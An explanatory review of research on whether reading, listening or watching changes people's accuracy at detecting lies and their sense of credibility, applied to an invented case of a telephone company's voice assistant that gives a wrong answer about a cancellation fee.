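# Do text, audio and video change how people judge an AI's honesty and persuasiveness?

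## Four judgments that are easily confused

People judge a message partly by its *modality*, the form in which it reaches them, which can be a transcript (a written record of the words spoken), audio, silent video, or video with sound. Psychologists have studied this since at least the 1940s, usually by letting some people lie or tell the truth and asking strangers which they did. The same question now applies to AI systems, which once only wrote but can now also speak, and some of which have a face. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation.

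In an invented case, a customer calls a telephone company and asks whether there is a fee for leaving a contract early. The company's voice assistant says, in a warm and confident tone, that there is no fee, but the fee is actually £90. The customer cancels, then complains, and three reviewers examine the exchange. One reads the transcript, one listens to the audio, and one watches a video in which the assistant speaks through an animated face. If their manager asks whether the assistant was honest, they may well interpret the question differently.

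One of these is the *veracity judgment*, a judge's decision that a statement is a lie or the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition, in which a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends that person to believe it. If the assistant took its answer from an old price list, the answer was false but not a lie. Laboratory studies mostly avoid this problem because their speakers know the truth about what they describe. A reviewer of an AI system can look up the contract to settle whether the answer was false, but also needs to know what information the assistant had to judge whether it lied.

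An *authenticity judgment* is about whether a recording shows something that really happened or was fabricated. The assistant's voice is synthetic, but the recording is authentic if the call took place as recorded. Since July 2026, OpenAI has put a watermark into supported audio from its GPT‑Live voice models, and a public tool detects it. The reviewer can learn from a positive result where the sound came from, but not whether the answer about the fee was true or whether the call took place. A clip that somebody generated with the same software to embarrass the company would also test positive.

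*Credibility* is how believable a speaker or message seems, whether or not it is true. Researchers often measure it with questions that do not mention lying. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* (Sporer and Ulatowska, 2021) distinguishes studies that ask judges directly whether a message is true from studies that ask for an impression of the speaker, such as "appears friendly" or "thinks hard". If an engineer gave the telephone assistant a flat, hesitant voice without changing its words, its credibility would probably fall, even though the fee would still be £90 and the recording would be just as genuine.

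The *persuasion effect* is the change in attitude or behaviour that a message causes, measured against a control group. One customer's cancellation cannot show this effect, because the customer might have cancelled anyway. Suppose 30 of 100 callers cancel after hearing that there is no fee, and 22 of 100 similar callers cancel after hearing nothing about fees. The effect is then eight percentage points. Some of the 30 may have cancelled even though they found the assistant dishonest, and some callers who stayed may have believed it.

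People easily confuse the four judgments because they use one to guess at another. A reviewer who cannot see the contract has little to go on except the wording and the voice, and may then take a believable voice as evidence that the answer was true.

### Discrimination and bias

The percentage of veracity judgments that are correct depends on both *discrimination*, which is how well a judge tells lies from truths, and any general leaning to believe or doubt. The usual leaning is *truth bias*, the tendency to call statements true more often than they are. Signal detection theory, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as a framework for decisions under uncertainty, provides separate measures of discrimination and bias.

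In this theory, each statement gives the judge an impression of deceptiveness that falls somewhere on a scale. The impressions from lies and from truths each form a bell curve. The curve for lies is centered a little higher on the scale, but the two overlap. The judge sets a threshold and calls every statement above it a lie. Discrimination is the distance between the centers of the curves, and bias depends on where the judge puts the threshold.

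Two proportions are enough to estimate both. Let H be the share of lies that the judge calls lies, and F the share of truths that the judge calls lies. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell lies from truths, and larger values mean better discrimination. A positive c means that the judge leans towards answering "truth", and a negative c means a leaning towards "lie". z is infinite when a judge catches every lie or none. *Deception and Communication Media* (Brundell, 2011), a doctoral thesis that uses these measures, describes a correction for this, which is to add half a case to the counts of correct and mistaken "lie" answers, and one case to the numbers of lies and truths,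 before calculating the proportions.

An invented example shows why the separation matters. Judges who receive statements in modality A correctly judge 80% of the truths and 40% of the lies, so H is 0.40 and F is 0.20. Their z values are −0.25 and −0.84, which gives a d′ of about 0.59 and a c of about 0.55. Judges who receive the same statements in modality B correctly judge 60% of both, so H is 0.60 and F is 0.40, which gives a d′ of about 0.51 and a c of 0.

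| | Modality A | Modality B |
|---|---|---|
| Truths judged correctly | 80% | 60% |
| Lies judged correctly | 40% | 60% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Bias (c) | 0.55 | 0 |
| Accuracy when half the statements are lies | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy when one in twenty is a lie | 78% | 60% |
| Lies missed per 1,000 statements, one in twenty a lie | 30 | 20 |
| Truths called lies per 1,000 statements, one in twenty a lie | 190 | 380 |

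With equal numbers of lies and truths, both groups score 60%. The judges in A discriminate slightly better, but their truth bias hides this. With the same d′ and no bias, they would get about 62% of both the lies and the truths right. Someone who looked only at the lies would conclude instead that B is a much better medium for catching them.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from 24,483 judges, who averaged 54% correct. Percentage correct and d′ correlated at 0.988 across the 207 groups of judges for which they could calculate both. Percentage correct is therefore a reasonable stand-in for discrimination in this literature, where the great majority of groups judged equal numbers of lies and truths. The share of lies caught is a much worse stand-in, because groups that caught more lies also tended to get fewer truths right (a correlation of −0.53).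 Bond and DePaulo attribute the differences between studies largely to the judges' thresholds. If viewers of video catch more lies than readers of transcripts, that might show only that video makes people more suspicious.

### When lies are rare

The *base rate* is the share of statements that are lies. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, and Hee Sun Park proposed a simple model of its effect: overall accuracy equals accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus accuracy on lies times the share of lies. For modality A with one lie in twenty, that is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 78%. Modality B stays at 60% whatever the base rate, because its judges do equally well on both kinds. If four in five statements were lies, A would drop to 48%. (The arithmetic assumes that judges keep the same threshold throughout; judges who know that lies are rare may move it.)

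The base rate also has a large effect in experiments. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the proportion of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages, with an average effect of r = 0.61.

A's 78% accuracy in the example is a poor reason to prefer it. Its judges miss 30 of the 50 lies in every thousand statements, against 20 for B, and a judge who believed everything would be 95% accurate without catching a single lie. But B's judges wrongly call 380 true statements lies, twice as many as A's. Sporer and Ulatowska warn about such false accusations in places such as airports, where few people lie, and recommend that researchers report accuracy on lies and on truths separately. Which error is worse depends on the setting. A company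 that reviews its assistant's calls can probably accept having to check many true answers for each false one it finds, but a system that cut off callers mid-sentence on the same evidence would be intolerable.

### How an AI gets a voice and a face

The telephone company could have built its assistant in two main ways. In a *cascaded voice system*, one model turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third model, the speech synthesiser, reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked like this. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) write in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that this sequence added delay and ignored cues such as tone and pacing. The language model receives only text, so the caller's irritation is lost unless the caller puts it into words. The warmth in "there is no fee" comes from the synthesiser, which had no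 part in working out the answer. Some synthesisers also take the earlier dialogue into account, so the tone can vary with context, but a listener has little reason to treat it as a sign of what evidence the language model had.

A *speech-to-speech model* takes in and produces sound directly, so one model produces both the words and the tone. This preserves details that transcription discards. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, see a trade-off because the single model's decisions are less visible than those of the cascade, which produces text between its stages that people can inspect.

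A model can have access to a speaker's tone without using it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis (2026)* compared models that take in speech directly with cascades built on the same language models. One of them, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its matching cascade, while another, Qwen2-Audio, behaved quite differently. The models retained information about how people spoke but did not use it, which the paper attributes more to training objectives than to architecture. These results are about how models process speech input, so they leave open whether the tone a speech-to-speech model produces is related to whether what it says is true.

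Many current products fit neither description exactly. GPT‑Live can listen and speak at the same time, and it passes harder questions to a separate model in the background. One model might therefore produce an answer about a cancellation fee and another set its tone, though the caller hears a single speaker. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, still offers the cascade alongside newer designs, for companies that want to check or change the text before anyone hears it. Callers are likely to notice which design they have reached. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), speech-to-speech systems scored 0.82 to 0.83 for turn-taking, and cascades scored 0.28 to 0.58. The result of an experiment that compares "voice" with "text" may therefore depend on which voice system it uses.

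An *avatar* is a visible animated or photorealistic figure through which an AI speaks. Zhang, Shen and Li (2026) argue in *EmbodiedHead* that users of text and voice systems miss social cues such as eye contact, facial expression and head motion, and they built an avatar to supply them. These cues can come from a different model than the one that composes the answer. Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *AVTR-1*. An external voice agent handles the conversation, and a separate model uses the sound to animate the avatar's head and face. For every video frame, this model predicts 42 numbers, three for the rotation of the head and 39 for the movement of the brows, eyes and mouth. It learned these movements from 926 hours of unscripted conversation between people. It also takes in the user's speech, so the face can react while the user is talking.

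In the invented case, the reviewer who watches the video sees a steady gaze that such a model computed from the audio. The gaze may well change how credible the assistant seems, but it adds no information about the fee. Companies already show customers faces like this. Microsoft names Commerzbank and the Government of Malta as users of its talking avatars for customer service.

### Watching and conversing

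Studies that compare media may vary the medium the speaker uses, the medium the judge receives, or whether the judge can reply. The three reviewers differ only in the medium they receive. They all judge the same call, with the same words, and none can ask the assistant anything. Comparing customers who phone with customers who type would change much more, because the assistant might word its answers differently in speech.

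The medium a speaker uses can affect results separately from the medium in which judges receive the message. Brundell had 42 participants question each other face to face, over a video link and over an audio link, and left them free to lie. They lied in 47% of their answers over audio and 39% over video. A difference like that changes the base rate of lies, and therefore the percentage of answers judges get right, even if the judges are equally perceptive in both conditions. In a later experiment, Brundell removed the picture from some recordings and added it to others. How easily judges detected the lies depended on the medium in which the speaker had been recorded, not the one in which the judges received the message. Because the recordings came from only two speakers, this result is more a reason to treat the two media as separate variables than a basis for generalising.

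Researchers disagree about whether being able to reply to a speaker helps people detect lies. David Buller and Judee Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory holds that people are sensitive to whether others are telling the truth. In their account, liars in a conversation adjust to signs of suspicion, while listeners try to hide their suspicion. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to Burgoon, defends the opposing view that truth bias makes people insensitive to deception whether or not they take part in the conversation.

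The experiments so far favour the second view. Bond and DePaulo found 11 studies that compared judges who talked with the speaker to judges who only observed. Discrimination, measured as a standardised difference between judgments of truths and of lies, was 0.286 for the conversation partners and 0.209 for the observers, a gap that chance could easily produce. Levine and colleagues found the same base-rate effect in both roles, and Brundell found no significant effect of interaction on either accuracy or bias. However, Bond and DePaulo concluded from their wider review that people tend to regard their conversation partners as honest, which would be a difference in bias.

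This evidence is more limited than the rest of the literature. Of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's review, only 33 talked with the person they were judging. In 224 groups, the judges observed the speaker talking to somebody else, often an experimenter. Most of what psychologists know about detecting lies therefore comes from people who, like the reviewers, judged a speaker without talking to them. Few experiments have examined the position of the customer, who could have asked the assistant which clause of the contract it was relying on.

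## Reading, listening or watching: which helps people catch lies?

Psychologists have tested many times whether people are better at catching human speakers' lies when they read, listen or watch. The largest collection of results is still Bond and DePaulo's review, which covers 206 documents dated between 1941 and 2005. In these studies, 4,435 people gave strangers 6,651 messages, some true and some false. The judges classified 54% of messages correctly on average, but they were right about 61.3% of the truths and only 47.6% of the lies. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 messages, each from a different speaker and a little under a minute long.

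Hartwig and Bond give the same average in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011). They add that accuracy varies little between settings and that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect lies. The medium can therefore make only a limited difference, and any experiment that finds a gap of 20 percentage points between two media probably warrants caution.

### The pooled results

In 50 of the studies that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, researchers had deliberately varied the medium in which judges received the messages. This gave 177 comparisons between one medium and another. Bond and DePaulo expressed each as a *d*, the difference in accuracy divided by a standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely scores spread. (It is a different quantity from the d′ of signal detection theory.)

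People were worst at catching lies when they watched silent video. They did worse than with video with sound (d = −0.44, 58 comparisons), audio (d = −0.37, 34 comparisons) or transcripts (d = −0.28, 10 comparisons). Results for transcripts, audio and video with sound did not differ significantly. Audio was very slightly behind video with sound (d = −0.06, 47 comparisons), but the margin of error only just included zero.

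These differences are small. The judges' overall advantage over guessing, about four percentage points, corresponds to a d of about 0.40, so a d of 0.1 is worth roughly one point. When Bond and DePaulo averaged across all studies instead of comparing media within them, judges scored 50.5% with silent video, 53.0% with audio and 54.0% with video and sound. Judges were therefore close to guessing when they watched without sound, and reached their usual modest accuracy when they could hear the words.

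The telephone company has no reason to show reviewers silent video, so it only needs to compare transcripts, audio and video with sound. Transcripts have the least evidence. Of the 384 groups of judges in the review, 262 watched video with sound, while only 22 used something other than video or audio, a category that includes transcripts. Five comparisons suggest that people are less inclined to believe a message when they read it than when they watch it with sound (d = −0.32), which would be a difference in bias. A later experiment, described below, found the opposite.

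More recent work has not changed these estimates. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data, but it focuses on truth bias and on the equal numbers of lies and truths in most experiments.

### Experiments in which the picture did harm

Some single experiments point to a much larger effect. The most famous took place on British television on 25 March 1994. *Media 'lies' face ultimate test of truth* (Watts, 1994) described the plan. The BBC science programme *Tomorrow's World* would show two interviews with the broadcaster Sir Robin Day, who would lie in one and tell the truth in the other. BBC Radio 1 would broadcast the interviews, the *Daily Telegraph* would print the text, and the public would ring in to say which interview contained the lies. Day talked about his favourite film, falsely naming *Gone With the Wind* when he preferred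 *Some Like It Hot*.

The next day, Watts reported in *'Politicians lie better on television'* that 87,000 viewers had called and 52% of them had identified the lie, compared with 64% of newspaper readers and 73% of radio listeners. The psychologist Richard Wiseman published the test in *Nature* as *The MegaLab truth test* (1995).

Because callers had to choose one of the two interviews, truth bias could not affect the scores, but many other things could. The programme's producer conceded in advance that the callers would be self-selected, and Radio 1 listeners probably differed from *Telegraph* readers in ways unrelated to the medium. Wiseman (1996), in *'MegaLab UK'*, described such events as participatory science demonstrations, which seems the right way to treat this one. All the callers, however many there were, judged one lie by one man, whose face may have been more convincing than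 his voice.

The medium also made a large difference when people judged confessions. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, recorded prison inmates confessing either to their own crime or to another inmate's, which they knew only from a one- or two-sentence description. Sixty-one students and 57 police investigators then judged ten confessions, five of them true, each from a different man. Those who listened were right 59.3% of the time, and those who watched 47.8%. The listeners believed 70% of the true confessions and 51% of the false ones, while the viewers believed 57% and 62%. The listeners were therefore better at distinguishing true confessions from false ones, rather than simply more trusting or more suspicious. Investigators who watched did worst, at 42.1%.

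Bradford, Goodman-Delahunty and Brooks (2013), in *The Impact of presentation modality on perceptions of truthful and deceptive confessions*, added a written version. Their 46 observers were significantly less accurate with video and sound than with audio or text, and scored below chance. The observers also had a strong tendency to believe confessions and detected few of the false ones. The sample was small, but the result agrees with Kassin and colleagues' finding.

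The University of Portsmouth's *Listen closely* (2025) reports the largest recent difference, from an experiment with 120 participants. Participants acted as interviewers and either heard a mock suspect or both saw and heard one. They had to remember what the suspect said, think of follow-up questions and decide whether the suspect was honest. They judged honesty correctly 61.7% of the time with audio alone and 35% with audio and video. Those who could see the suspect were also more inclined to suspect deception, and asked fewer and poorer questions. The researchers attribute this to mental overload, because following sound and picture together leaves less capacity for the task. In most other experiments, participants only judge honesty, so overload may matter more in this one.

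### Experiments in which it made little difference

A common complaint about this research is that a student who lies for course credit has little to lose. *Video killed the radio star?* (Evanoff, Porter and Black, 2014) instead tested high-stakes lies, using 20 televised pleas for the return of a missing relative or for information about one. Ten of the pleas came from sincere relatives and ten from people whom overwhelming evidence later showed to have killed the missing person. The clips averaged about 17 seconds. The researchers randomly assigned 231 students to a transcript, audio, silent video or video with sound, and each student judged all 20 pleas.

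Evanoff and colleagues expected people to judge most accurately from transcripts or audio. Accuracy was 54.1% for transcripts, 52.8% for audio, 52.0% for silent video and 51.2% for video with sound. This order fits their prediction, but differences this small could easily arise by chance (F = 0.91, p = 0.44). Readers differed mainly in trusting more pleas, calling about 12 of the 20 honest, compared with about 10 in the other groups. As a result, they recognised 63% of the sincere relatives but only 45% of the killers. The researchers suggest that transcripts contain too few emotional cues to arouse suspicion, so readers believe the speaker by default.

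A study by the information systems researcher Joey George and five co-authors, which George summarised on the LSE business blog, varied both the medium and the nationalities of speakers and judges. Students in the United States, Spain and India exaggerated their achievements in a scholarship application and then answered questions about it in a recorded interview. The researchers cut about 20 interviews from each country into 32 segments, half honest and half dishonest, and presented eight in each of four media. Each American, Spanish or Indian judge assessed the segments from one country. The judges did worst with silent video and about equally well with the other three media, as Bond and DePaulo also found. They most often said they relied on the tone or pitch of the voice, fidgeting and vague answers. Judges did no worse when reading transcripts, although they could not hear the voice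 or see fidgeting.

*Deception detection, transmission, and modality in age and sex* (Sweeney and Ceci, 2014) tested how well people detect lies that nobody had been told to tell. A research assistant who badly needed a job made three deliberate mistakes while writing down a volunteer's answers. A supervisor then told the volunteer that the assistant would get the job only if there were no more than two mistakes, and asked how the assistant had done. Some volunteers lied to protect the assistant. Afterwards, 77 older adults and 84 students judged 24 clips, eight in each medium. They were right 68% of the time with video and sound, 64% with audio alone and 54% with silent video. The four-point difference between video with sound and audio alone was not statistically significant. It came entirely from the students, who scored 75% with the picture and 68% without it, while the older adults scored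 61% either way.

These scores are unusually high for this field, and the design may explain some of them. A volunteer who admitted to three mistakes was telling the truth, and few people would invent mistakes that might lose a stranger a job. Judges who could hear the answer therefore had a good clue in its content, which would help explain the gap between silent video and the rest. Transcripts would have contained the same clue, but Sweeney and Ceci did not include them, so the study provides little evidence about them.

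### A preregistered test

*I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment, which compared video with sound, audio and text. Before collecting any data, the researchers registered their prediction that people who watched the video would do worse than people who listened or read. They reasoned that most visual signs that people commonly associate with lying are useless, while some features of what people say, such as how much detail they give, do differ between lies and truths. Removing the picture should therefore lead judges to rely more on the better evidence.

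For the recordings, the researchers interviewed 14 people about a bad experience, such as an accident or a crime. Each person described one real event and one they had made up. The resulting 28 statements averaged 95 seconds, or about 250 words. The research assistants knew the speakers, so they could check which stories were true. The 246 judges took part online. The researchers randomly assigned each judge to one medium and gave them eight statements, four true and four false, each from a different speaker. After each statement, the judges rated its credibility from 1 to 10 and then decided whether it was truthful or deceptive.

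| | Audio | Transcript | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truths judged correctly | 60.7% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Lies judged correctly | 39.3% | 39.5% | 36.6% |
| Average of the two | 50.0% | 49.1% | 47.4% |
| Credibility of truths (1–10) | 5.93 | 6.02 | 5.91 |
| Credibility of lies (1–10) | 6.03 | 6.03 | 6.09 |

The medium had no significant effect on accuracy (F = 0.45, p = 0.64) or credibility (F = 0.02, p = 0.98). F compares the differences between groups with what random variation would produce, and a value near or below 1 gives no sign of a real difference. Truth bias was also about the same in each medium, so the experiment did not reproduce Evanoff and colleagues' finding that readers were more trusting.

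It is easy to read this as proof that the medium makes no difference, but a non-significant result shows only that the data are compatible with no difference. They may be compatible with other values too. A rough calculation gives an idea of which ones. Someone who guesses on eight statements will get a score that varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 17.7 percentage points. If the 246 judges were evenly divided, each medium had 82, and the standard error of the difference between two media was

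17.7 × √(2/82) ≈ 2.8 percentage points.

Audio beat video with sound by 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 points in favour of video to 8 points in favour of audio. An experiment of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 8 points between two media. It would almost certainly have detected the 11.5-point difference that Kassin and colleagues found, but it could easily have missed a difference of 3 or 4 points, about the gap between silent video and video with sound in the pooled data.

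Bogaard and colleagues calculated that 111 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect, and they recruited more than twice as many so that each medium would also receive at least 500 judgments. However, the calculation was for an interaction, in which the medium affects truths and lies differently. Their prediction was about overall accuracy, and an effect on that takes more participants to detect.

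To show that two media are practically equal, researchers would have to state in advance the largest difference they consider unimportant, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. For a margin of 3 percentage points, they would need about 600 judges per medium, each judging eight statements. Apart from the *Tomorrow's World* test, which had a single speaker and self-selected callers, none of the experiments described here comes close to that size. Evanoff and colleagues, who also got a null result, estimated their test's statistical power at only 0.25.

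Another problem with the null result is that the judges could not tell the lies from the truths in any of the three media. On average they were right slightly less than half the time, and they rated the lies as slightly more credible than the truths. If judges get no useful information from the words, the voice or the face, removing one of these cannot make them less accurate. The medium might still matter for lies that are easier to detect.

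### Why the results disagree

The experiments in which seeing the speaker made judges less accurate do not fit the simplest explanation, overload, very well. Distracted judges should drift towards guessing, which gives 50% accuracy, but Bradford and colleagues' viewers scored below chance, and the viewers in the Portsmouth experiment scored 35%. To score below chance, judges have to be picking up something related to lying and misinterpreting it. The liars in those recordings may have looked more honest than the truth-tellers.

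The stakes don't fit the pattern of results either. The medium made no significant difference to accuracy for the killers, who had more to lose than any other speakers in these experiments, but it made a large difference for the inmates, who were taking part in a study for $20 and had almost nothing to lose. Bond and DePaulo did find that motivated speakers looked less honest. With silent video, judges called 47% of their messages truthful, compared with 54% for unmotivated speakers. Motivation had no such effect on how honest people sounded. High stakes might therefore make viewers more suspicious than listeners, though that alone would not make them better or worse at telling lies from truths.

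The choice of speakers probably explains more. Judges differ little in ability, but speakers differ a great deal in how easy they are to read. In Sweeney and Ceci's experiment, accuracy was 67% when judging young men and 53% when judging older men, a much bigger gap than between audio and video with sound. Levine, Daiku and Masip argued in 2022 that the number of speakers and the total number of judgments matter more in these experiments than the number of judges, but most studies have many judges and few speakers.

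Suppose that adding a picture makes no difference on average, but changes accuracy for individual speakers with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an invented figure). In a study with S speakers, the average effect would then vary by chance with a standard deviation of 15/√S points. With ten speakers that is 4.7 points, so about one study in twenty would find a difference of more than 9 points in either direction, even with a million judges. With one speaker, the 21-point difference between radio and television in Wiseman's test would not be unusual.

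The available results look roughly like this. The gap between audio and video with sound was largest where judges had the fewest statements to go on:

| | Statements | Transcript | Audio | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The MegaLab truth test* | 2 | 64% | 73% | 52% |
| Kassin and colleagues | 10 | – | 59% | 48% |
| Evanoff and colleagues | 20 | 54% | 53% | 51% |
| Sweeney and Ceci | 24 | – | 64% | 68% |
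| Bogaard and colleagues | 28 | 49% | 50% | 47% |

Five experiments are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in many other ways. But another feature of their design supports the same conclusion. Kassin and colleagues used each inmate only once. If two or three of the men who gave false confessions happened to look sincere, seeing them would have lowered the viewers' scores. In the experiment by Bogaard and colleagues, every speaker told both a truth and a lie. Looking sincere would have helped judges recognize a speaker's truth but misled them about the lie, and these effects would largely cancel out across the judges. The comparison by Bogaard and colleagues is therefore more trustworthy, despite the floor effect.

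On this evidence, the reviewer with the transcript is probably about as good at spotting a human liar as the colleagues who listen or watch, though a difference of a few percentage points in either direction is possible. The evidence that video seriously harms lie detection comes from a handful of experiments, at least some of which used very few speakers. The evidence that readers have an advantage is even weaker. Evanoff and colleagues cite a 2006 study of criminal suspects' statements, by Davis, Markus and Walters, in which observers did best with audio and worst with transcripts.

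One reason readers do not do better may be that they do not know what to look for. Before judging any statements, participants in Bogaard and colleagues' study said which of 17 features of speech they associated with lying. Earlier research had found that ten of the features differ between lies and truths, but as a group the participants recognised only two, incoherence and inconsistency. They disagreed about detail, with 35% thinking that liars give less, 37% thinking that they give more, and 27% seeing no difference.

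*Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate* reports three experiments, with 109, 88 and 144 participants, in which some people judged statements only by how detailed they were. In all three, these people were more accurate than those given no guidance, and merely being able to see the speaker did not make them less accurate. When the speaker is human, telling people what to pay attention to may therefore help more than changing the medium. Giving the telephone company's reviewers the same advice would be risky, because a language model can add plausible detail to a false answer as easily as to a true one.

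## Demeanour: why seeming honest and being honest come apart

Sound and picture barely improve accuracy, but they do let a judge hear and see the speaker's *demeanour*. *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) separates demeanour from cues and from content. A cue is a specific behaviour that an observer can count or time, such as a speech error or a glance away. Demeanour is the impression that many cues create together, such as confidence or friendliness. Content is what the words mean in their context. For example, the number of details in a story is a cue, but whether those details make sense and fit the known facts is a matter of content.

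Demeanour can make a liar more believable. In *Cognitive Biases and Nonverbal Cue Availability in Detecting Deception*, Burgoon, Blair and Strom (2008) questioned people about a mock theft, and some of them lied. Observers then read, heard or watched a complete interview, with sound included in the video. The more they could hear and see of the liars, the more credible they found their demeanour and the more complete, clear and honest they found their answers. Observers who watched the video rated the liars as more credible than the truth-tellers. Those who only listened were best at telling the two apart.

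Other speakers might not have produced this reversal, since the medium had no significant effect on credibility in Bogaard and colleagues' experiment.

### The cues people use and the cues that track lying

Psychologists have offered two explanations for why people catch so few lies. People may rely on the wrong signs, or there may be few good signs to rely on. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, by Hartwig and Bond, tested both with Egon Brunswik's *lens model*, a framework for studying judgments based on uncertain evidence. The model compares how closely each behavioural cue is related to whether someone is lying with how closely it is related to whether observers think they are.

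A meta-analysis of 128 documents, covering 4,638 speakers and 18,837 judges, calculated how strongly 66 cues correlated with being judged deceptive. This avoided asking people for their reasons, which they may not know. In a separate survey of 58 countries, averted gaze was the most commonly named sign of lying in 51 of them. But in the meta-analysis, averted gaze had only a modest influence on how people judged actual speakers, and seeming incompetent had the largest.

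Hartwig and Bond then took correlations between the same cues and actual lying from data that Bella DePaulo and colleagues had collected for a 2003 meta-analysis. A selection shows how far the two sets of correlations can differ. Positive numbers point towards deception and negative ones towards honesty.

| Cue | Correlation with being judged deceptive | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
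| Pleasant face | −0.44 | −0.05 |
| Sounding uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| More details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Averted gaze | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Higher pitch | 0.07 | 0.14 |

People who seemed competent were much more likely to be believed but hardly more likely to be honest, although the figure for lying comes from only 90 speakers. A baby face helped speakers to be believed as much as a detailed story did (−0.37 for both), even though how childlike a face looks doesn't depend on whether the speaker is telling the truth.

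Still, people generally associated the right behaviours with lying, though they gave them too much weight. Cues that correlated more strongly with judgments of lying also tended to correlate more strongly with actual lying. The correlation between the two sets of figures was 0.59 across the 57 cues with data on both, and 0.72 in 25 groups of speakers for whom researchers had measured both. The average cue had a correlation of about 0.25 with judgments and only 0.09 with lying.

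Judges use many cues at once, so the last step combined them. If certain errors are unrelated to each other, accuracy is the product of three numbers:

accuracy = R(lying) × R(judgment) × G

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Accuracy here is the correlation between judgments and the truth. A correlation of 0.21 corresponds to the familiar 54% correct. R(lying) is how well a statistical formula can predict from behaviour who is lying. R(judgment) is how well such a formula can predict whom people will call a liar. G is how closely the two formulas agree.

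According to the equation, accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23 if people weighted the cues perfectly (G = 1). If lying were as predictable from behaviour as the things people judge in other fields, where the average R is 0.80, the same judges would reach 0.47. Hartwig and Bond therefore conclude that people fail to detect lies mainly because valid cues are scarce.

G is the least certain of these numbers. Hartwig and Bond could not measure it, so they calculated it by dividing 0.21 by the other two. If the errors are slightly correlated, as they are in other fields, G could be as low as 0.73. Perfect weighting would then raise accuracy to about 0.27, which is still low. Levine also objects that lens models treat cues as independent when they occur in clusters. This is a good reason not to read the table as a list of separate causes. The objection matters less for the combined estimates,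 because multiple regression can account for overlapping cues.

Even for the best-known cues, the measured difference between lies and truths has shrunk as evidence accumulated. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, compared four meta-analyses and found that only two cues, higher pitch and larger pupils, consistently distinguished lies from truths. The standardised difference in pitch, d, was 2.26 in 1981, 0.21 in 2003 and 0.18 in 2006. If pitch follows one bell curve for lies and another for truths, a judge using the best possible cut-off would be right in Φ(d/2) of cases, where Φ(d/2) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of d/2. That implies 87% accuracy for the 1981 figure and 54% for the 2003 figure. For eye contact, the difference across 32 studies was 0.01, too small to help a judge.

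Pitch is one of the few useful cues that listeners have and readers lack, but adding video may distract from it. George (2023) found that people who only listened relied on the voice, while those who also saw video relied mostly on a few visible cues, such as averted gaze. However, this finding rests on participants' own lists of their reasons, and the lens model gives grounds for doubting such lists.

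### People who look honest

Levine proposed *truth-default theory* in a 2014 article, which Targow (2020) reprinted in *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief* to the Supreme Court of California. According to the theory, people normally accept what others tell them without considering that it might be a lie. They become suspicious when they notice something such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner or a conflict with known facts. This default serves people well because most communication is honest, and they usually discover lies later, through evidence or a confession.

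Asking people whether a statement is a lie makes them suspicious, so experiments probably understate how trusting people are in daily life. The telephone company's reviewers are in a similar position because their manager has asked them about honesty, whereas the customer had no such warning.

*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* applies truth-default theory to Bond and DePaulo's data. The *veracity effect* is the tendency to judge truths more accurately than lies, which follows from truth bias. If only one statement in twenty had been a lie, the judges in that data would have scored 60.6% overall instead of about 54%, without judging either truths or lies more accurately.

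The theory also explains why demeanour misleads. Levine describes an *honest demeanour*, a set of 11 behaviours and impressions that occur together and make people seem honest whether or not they are. People differ greatly in how much of it they have. Suppose strangers believe Anna 80% of the time and Ben 40% of the time, regardless of whether they are lying. The strangers will correctly judge 80% of Anna's truths and 20% of her lies, and 40% of Ben's truths and 60% of his lies. Their accuracy averages 50%, even though they hold firm and consistent views of both people.

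Now suppose a researcher records only a lie from Anna and a truth from Ben. Accuracy drops to 30%, whereas with a truth from Anna and a lie from Ben it rises to 70%. An experiment with few speakers can therefore produce scores well below chance, as some video experiments did, even if nobody's behaviour changes when they lie.

Levine separately argues that average accuracy is slightly above chance because a few people are transparent liars. If one liar in six were obvious and judges guessed about everyone else, they would catch 58% of the lies and be right 54% of the time overall.

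*Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* tested these ideas using more than 45,000 judgments and several messages from each speaker. Some messages were easier to judge than others, but no speakers were easier to judge overall. This is evidence against transparency as a stable trait, but it fits the idea of an honest demeanour, because the same speaker's truths and lies could differ in how easy they were to judge. Earlier research found apparent differences in how readable people are, but these may be differences in how believable they are.

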